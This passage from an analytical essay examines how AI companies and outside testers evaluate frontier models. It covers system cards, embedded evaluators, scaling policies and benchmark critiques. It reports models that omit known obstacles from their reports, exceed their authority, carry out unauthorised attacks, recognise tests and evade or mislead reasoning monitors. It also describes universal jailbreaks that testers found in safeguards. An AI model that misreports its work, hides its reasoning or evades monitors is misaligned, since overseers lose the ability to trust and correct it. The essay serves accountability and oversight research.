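It is harder to say which way the fundraising pushed OpenAI. Investors might like a company to avoid a scandal, but they might also worry that its best models will keep failing. The Journal called the cancellation one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress, and a company raising money would not want that coverage.

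The earlier example with invented numbers gave a likelihood ratio of 6 for a company that shelves a model quietly, and 1.5 for one that announces its model is too dangerous to sell. This case is probably between the two, because OpenAI discussed the cancellation with a newspaper but said things that would put buyers off. If a concerned company would have shelved the model with probability 0.3, and a reputation-seeking company under this much legal pressure with probability 0.15, the ratio is 2. Someone who started at even odds would put the chance that OpenAI was mainly concerned about harm at 67 per cent. A reader who thinks the investigations left OpenAI no choice should hardly change their estimate.

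### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra raise a further doubt. According to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), particularly when working as agents. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this fault.

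In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work poorly to users. In November, OpenAI released a model that was worse in a similar way than the one already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra's reports may have been far less honest than the newer model's, or its habit of exceeding its authority may have been the deciding reason. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard between September and November. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests would help show which explanation is right.

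GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make the models' similar alignment scores less reassuring. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models improve. Whether he is right depends on how much of the models' good behaviour in tests happens because they are being tested, which nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI published all these findings at the launch, including the ones that made its new product look worse.

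### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

On 24 November, a week after that launch, Axios published *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which remain unreleased. These models are reportedly far more capable than anything on sale and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

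OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Neither reply disputes the employees' description or confirms it with numbers. Mills gives no failure rates or test scores, and the sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether these models misbehave in one run in ten or one in ten thousand. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

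A story about models too powerful to release could serve as advertising, and it appeared around the time of Anthropic's share offering. But employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which a company would be unlikely to put in an advertisement. OpenAI's published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra's evaluation awareness and ability to evade monitors also suggest that the safety concerns weren't only marketing, though those findings are about a less capable model.

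Some people at the companies are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Testing before release would then have no bearing on the most capable models, and the public might never see a system card for them. OpenAI has begun to move its checks earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. Outsiders would need to see the results of such tests, even for models that are never sold, to judge whether the employees are right.

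## Government and independent testers: what they found and whom they depend on

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, test models before and after release. Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do similar work. These outside testers have found serious faults that company staff missed. But no developer has to give them access, so they depend on the companies they examine.

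The two government bodies have worked together since 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In an early joint exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

### Faults that outsiders found

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had found in their systems. The clearest case is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government tester, had early access to learn how the product was built, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way round those protections that worked about half the time.

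| Found by | Fault | Before or after release | Seriousness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT agent | After | A skilled attacker could sometimes control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites | Within one business day |
| UK AISI | More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | From May to August 2025, before and during two launches | Some allowed universal jailbreaks of the monitoring | Various fixes; no times given |
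| CAISI and UK AISI | Several weaknesses in Anthropic's filters | Some before, some after; Anthropic doesn't say which | Some let harmful requests through undetected | Patches and better detection; no times given |
| CAISI and UK AISI | A universal jailbreak of Claude | Not stated | It exposed a whole class of weaknesses | Anthropic redesigned the safeguards; no time given |
| CAISI and UK AISI | A later universal jailbreak of Claude | Not stated | Effective, according to Anthropic | Still in progress in September 2025 |

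The ChatGPT agent flaws were serious, and OpenAI fixed them very quickly, but customers already had the product. The case is a good argument for outside testing but a weaker one for testing before release. Delaying a launch to look for a flaw gains less if the developer can fix it in a day, unless criminals find it first.

The biological safeguards are a better example of testing before release, because UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them over about three months. OpenAI gave the testers help that no criminal would have, including versions of its models without some safeguards, the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and immunity from account bans. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without this help. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. UK AISI could still find universal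 jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is vaguer about dates, but it describes a redesign that is probably more useful than a patch for a single jailbreak. A redesign can also stop similar jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

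Almost everything public about these faults comes from the companies that had them. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same and also thanks both companies for their access. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits, so it plainly saw some commercial value in describing the repairs, but the repairs were still real.

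OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that summer and published the results on 27 August 2025. Anthropic ran its behavioural tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models rarely gave false answers in its tests for made-up facts, but refused up to 70 per cent of the questions.

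All of these models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have stopped a release. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, did better on several of the problems, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's tests caused the improvement. A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, but it may hold back if it expects the other company to do the same.

### Staying on the companies' good side

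Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought that short testing periods, limited access and unaffordable tests all followed from this. This matters even if a company never threatens anyone, because testers know that it can choose not to invite them next time.

In response to OpenAI's comments, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six after noticing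 gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last trip.

So a good relationship got the investigators more data, but the wish to preserve such relationships affected what they wrote. It is hard to say whether readers gained or lost overall. The investigators could not have produced their report without access, and it was unflattering to OpenAI. UK AISI has also published unwelcome results, such as its finding that Astra was more likely than older models to carry out an unauthorised attack.

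### How long testers get

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

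miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures, mostly from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so an individual figure could be wrong. The list also leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
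| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly within a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
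| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times clearly fell after GPT-4, but since 2024 they have varied without an obvious trend. METR had three weeks with o3, which is consistent with the Financial Times's reporting because different testers got different amounts of time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most such tests. METR came closest to that with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

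How much these differences matter depends on what a tester can do in the time available. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, divides testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests with some expert red-teaming take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. UK AISI has surely become faster since then, but three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 still looks like enough time for little more than the lightest tier.

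As a hypothetical example, suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular fault on each working day. Its chance of finding the fault would be 14 per cent within three days, 23 per cent within five and 64 per cent within twenty. Short tests probably do worse than this, because testers spend the first days learning how a new model works.

A tester can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research, which had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It decided that proper experiments would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than passing the model after a hurried look, but Anthropic released the model on schedule and the public went without a second opinion on whether the model schemed.

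Even with more time, testers would be limited by access, computing power and money. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage cap. Larger tests also need more computing power than many of them can afford. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, one AI developer told him not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

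METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That should pay for staff and computers, but METR still can't test an unreleased model unless the model's developer agrees.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India, provide unusually good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners. The law required many polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory picked and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years.

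For these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the usual spread between factories), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

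The result is stronger than one might expect, since the researchers didn't change the pollution limits or the fines. But they changed the assignment, the payment and the rechecks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. That matters for AI, where testers have so far changed these one at a time. For example, several nonprofits refuse payment for particular projects, but the developer still chooses the tester.

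AI testers look more trustworthy than Gujarat's auditors for two reasons. METR and Apollo are specialists with public reputations and would be ruined if they were caught falsifying a result, whereas an obscure auditor could lie about hundreds of chimneys without much risk. Outsiders can also rerun some tests once a model is on sale. I expect bias in AI testing to be much subtler than invented readings, such as a softer adjective, a question nobody asks, or a paragraph left out.

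AI test results are also harder to check than pollution readings. Technicians who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, but competent teams can disagree about how to test whether a model deceives people. Some of the most important evidence concerns training and unreleased models, which nobody can recheck without the developer's permission. Factories in Gujarat also couldn't refuse an audit, and a regulator could punish them if they failed. Better AI auditors might report more honestly and still change little if developers can ignore them or stop inviting them. The experiment therefore gives us good reason to worry about who picks the testers, but not to expect harm from AI to fall as much as pollution did.

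### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could watch a model during training, when many of the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for working inside the company because many risks depend on its monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning the model.

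Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against this kind of commercial tie. Of all the arrangements since September, this one most resembles the old system in Gujarat.

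Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides.

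Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic says it may relax this requirement later. A trial period is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable until it gets better terms.

These terms may be partly a result of pressure. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. Within ten days it had given METR the right to publish. Either way, the METR agreement gives outsiders real access and lets them publish without Anthropic's approval, which is one of the predictions for a company that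 tests mainly to prevent harm.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

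These are useful questions, but the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, will publish what it asked for and was refused, and can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

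Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will get an unredacted report. OpenAI and Anthropic staff have said that the most worrying models are ones their companies may never release. If they're right, the public part of Transluce's assessment will leave out the most worrying models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project involving six people over four months. Apollo can publish its methods and conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes these terms and concludes that the partners are credible and the investigations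 valuable, but that Altman's pledge remains unmet.

The limits on talking to staff may be the most damaging. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees are the people who "tell you what you're missing". One example is the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff had noticed the message board, but the leaders handling the outage said they hadn't known about it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to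 deepen its relationships with them.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way, an employee who has seen colleagues fired will probably hesitate before telling an assessor something awkward.

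### Who should choose the examiners

In an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, objected that the companies are promising to write their own auditing rules and pick their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it.

Stosz now works for Transluce, so he has an interest in the outcome, though his employer has since benefited from the system he criticised. OpenAI also chose Transluce after Transluce had revealed that OpenAI's agents hacked US and Australian government websites, and chose METR after METR's report on Hugging Face. A company looking for lenient examiners would have picked others. But a company can still keep tough examiners away from its worst problem by deciding which models they see and which employees they meet.

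Leaving all testing to governments has drawbacks too. Like the nonprofits, CAISI and UK AISI rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. President Trump has also dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax", so CAISI might not be free to publish whatever it found. Government experts know things that no nonprofit does about some questions, such as whether a model could help build a weapon, but I would trust METR more in a dispute over whether a company ignored its own staff.

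The Gujarat experiment suggests a compromise that wouldn't need a new law. Several developers could pay into one fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators, set their questions and have a second team recheck some of the work. Developers could still screen evaluators for security and conflicts of interest, but they couldn't replace one whose findings embarrassed them. Agreeing to this would therefore be better evidence of a company's motives than hiring even the best evaluator itself.

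The new arrangements still wouldn't make anyone act on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

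## Promises, published reports and laws: the record across companies

Most of the cases so far became famous because something unusual happened, so they are a poor sample of how AI companies test. A developer doesn't make headlines by testing carefully and finding nothing, or by skipping a test and having no accident. Looking at what many companies promised, published and asked of lawmakers probably gives a fairer picture.

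### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model couldn't become dangerous between tests. If a test triggered before the protections were ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

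The board could revise the policy, and Anthropic could imagine loosening it a great deal in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it should not relax a model's protections just because other companies' models were already dangerous.

Anthropic promoted the pledge as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

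Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The tests had turned out to be less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
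- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections by itself. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

A slightly later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless competitors continue, the competitors will set the pace and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

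These reasons are serious, because the old policy could have stopped a company indefinitely while its rivals continued if it could neither rule out a danger nor build the required protection. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition just as easily in 2023, when it was receiving credit for the pledge. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels of danger at which keeping it would have been hardest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable.

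In a personal post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider defended the change. The insider pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers made no similar commitments, but conceded that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter went further, saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If he is right, employees contributed to the misunderstanding.

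In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

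On paper, OpenAI's policy is now stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic promises to meet its most ambitious recommendations only if it is confident the other relevant developers are meeting them too. So if nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI must still meet its requirements, but Anthropic doesn't have to meet those recommendations. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exception.

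### Thresholds that move when models get close

One prediction was that a company that tests mainly for its reputation would relax a threshold as its own models approached it. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can easily check their timing.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Routine tests every six months instead of three | Anthropic had finished its last round three days late |
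| 14 May 2025 | More kinds of malicious insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that month |
| 24 February 2026 | Pause pledge dropped | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research |
| 2 April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" defined as faster progress in AI, not more productive researchers | Five days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview |
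| 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised | Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 |

The pattern fits the prediction fairly well. In the April change, which it called a clarification, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet, because researchers can become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast. But a company also discovers that a rule is badly written when it first has to apply it, so even a sincere company would make many of its changes then. Anthropic says that the extra time between tests avoids rushed work and that the May 2026 revision tracks the real danger better. It also published most of the changes with the old and new wording marked, which makes them easy to criticize.

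Version 3.0 did add a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades in public. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic, grading itself, says in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters. It says the system did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

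Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

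This pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it never intended to slow down. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the pause doesn't replace the pledge, because Anthropic chose when to stop and will choose when to resume. Outsiders therefore can't predict whether it would do the same if a rival were about to overtake it.

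### Scoring the companies

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

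By comparison, METR found that eleven of the twelve safety frameworks published by December 2025 had a policy on protecting weights. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, but companies seem to promise this protection much more often than they show any evidence of it. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security. Companies have good reason to keep some details from thieves, but less reason to hide whether an outsider has checked their security.

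The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and eight independent experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D on planning for existential risks. The July 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm.

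The institute chose the indicators, so they reflect its concerns, and a grade for published policies is weak evidence of whether a company's tests catch faults. OpenAI got one of the two best grades about seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The index is more useful for showing how wide the gap is between the best and worst companies. A reader who knows only the long system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI will overestimate how much testing the industry reports.

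### Testing with and without safeguards

Even a company that publishes its results may have tested its model only before or only after adding safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should do both. The first test shows how much harm someone could do by stealing the model or getting past its safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

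| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability** | May be safe behind a monitored service; the weights need strong protection | Not safe to release in any form |

Neither test alone would distinguish between two situations. A model that refuses every request might be harmless, or it might be very dangerous once someone finds a jailbreak.

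Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results both with and without a model's safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its model o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't report how often it still refused or how the version with safeguards performed. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, although it let customers retrain the model in ways that could easily remove them. Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1, stating that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users. The report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation.

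They also tried their method on four models. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated dangerous knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They then rewrote some of the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15 per cent. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. These rates are rough because there were only 39 requests, and the researchers say they are not a judgment of any model's safety.

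Bowen and colleagues argue that testing safeguards on a harmless model shows whether they will be good enough for a dangerous one. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so how often a model refuses hardly matters if it can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards. Their reply is persuasive when a better model follows within months. Some practices have since improved, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed.

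### Conclusions that the results don't support

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked company practices on his site AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores for dangerous abilities and then concluded that their models were safe enough, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. Some of the scores looked alarming, particularly in biology, where models did as well as specialists or better. Readers couldn't tell what score would have led a company to a different conclusion. He also argued that weak testing methods made the models look less capable than they were, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

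The company might have an explanation internally, but if it publishes a conclusion without one, readers have to trust the developer, and the main reason to publish results is so that they don't have to. Setting a threshold in advance helps only if the test can reach it, and the test in Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 could not.

Anthropic conceded part of the criticism when it said indecisive tests were one reason for version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, it had admitted in its policy log that ruling out that a model had reached the research threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like.

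### When a safety score measures ability

A company can also publish a safety score that is accurate but mostly shows that its model has become cleverer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took the models' results from twelve ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and converted them to the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. That combination, which they used as the score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

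Next they ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 (or 100 per cent), opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If five models have the same ranking on both lists except that the last two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

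Two ethics benchmarks correlated with model ability in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, and its correlation with ability was 82.2 per cent, about the same as between the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams. MACHIAVELLI records whether a model seeks power or harms others in text adventure games. Its correlation was −49.9 per cent, so more able models tended to behave worse in the games, though they tended to be better at recognising moral considerations.

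A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on ETHICS and call this progress in safety without doing any safety work. It could do the same with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whose scores had a correlation of 81.2 per cent with general capabilities. It couldn't do this with a test of sycophancy, where the correlation was −66.8 per cent. OpenAI's release process lacked a sycophancy test in April 2025.

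A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine gives less dangerous advice, which helps patients whether or not it is called safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They compared models ranging from tiny to large, so the same correlations might not hold among the few leading models of 2026. Tests for dangerous abilities make it harder to present general improvement as safety progress, because a more capable model gets a more worrying result, though companies can also use that result as advertising.

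Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found other weaknesses. They classed 81 per cent as using fixed questions to test only for known problems, and two as looking for problems that nobody had foreseen. In 79 per cent, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they did it.

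One paper suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones. In a large set of real conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones. By this formula, the model would give an unwanted sexual answer in about 900 of every 100,000 conversations and a hateful one in about 7, so the sexual answers would be roughly 130 times as common. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The calculation ignores how much harm each answer does, so it would be of very little use to a developer assessing a rare request for help with a biological weapon.

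### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at rival companies criticized this publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic complained that xAI had documented no safety testing at all. Some people concluded that there hadn't been any.

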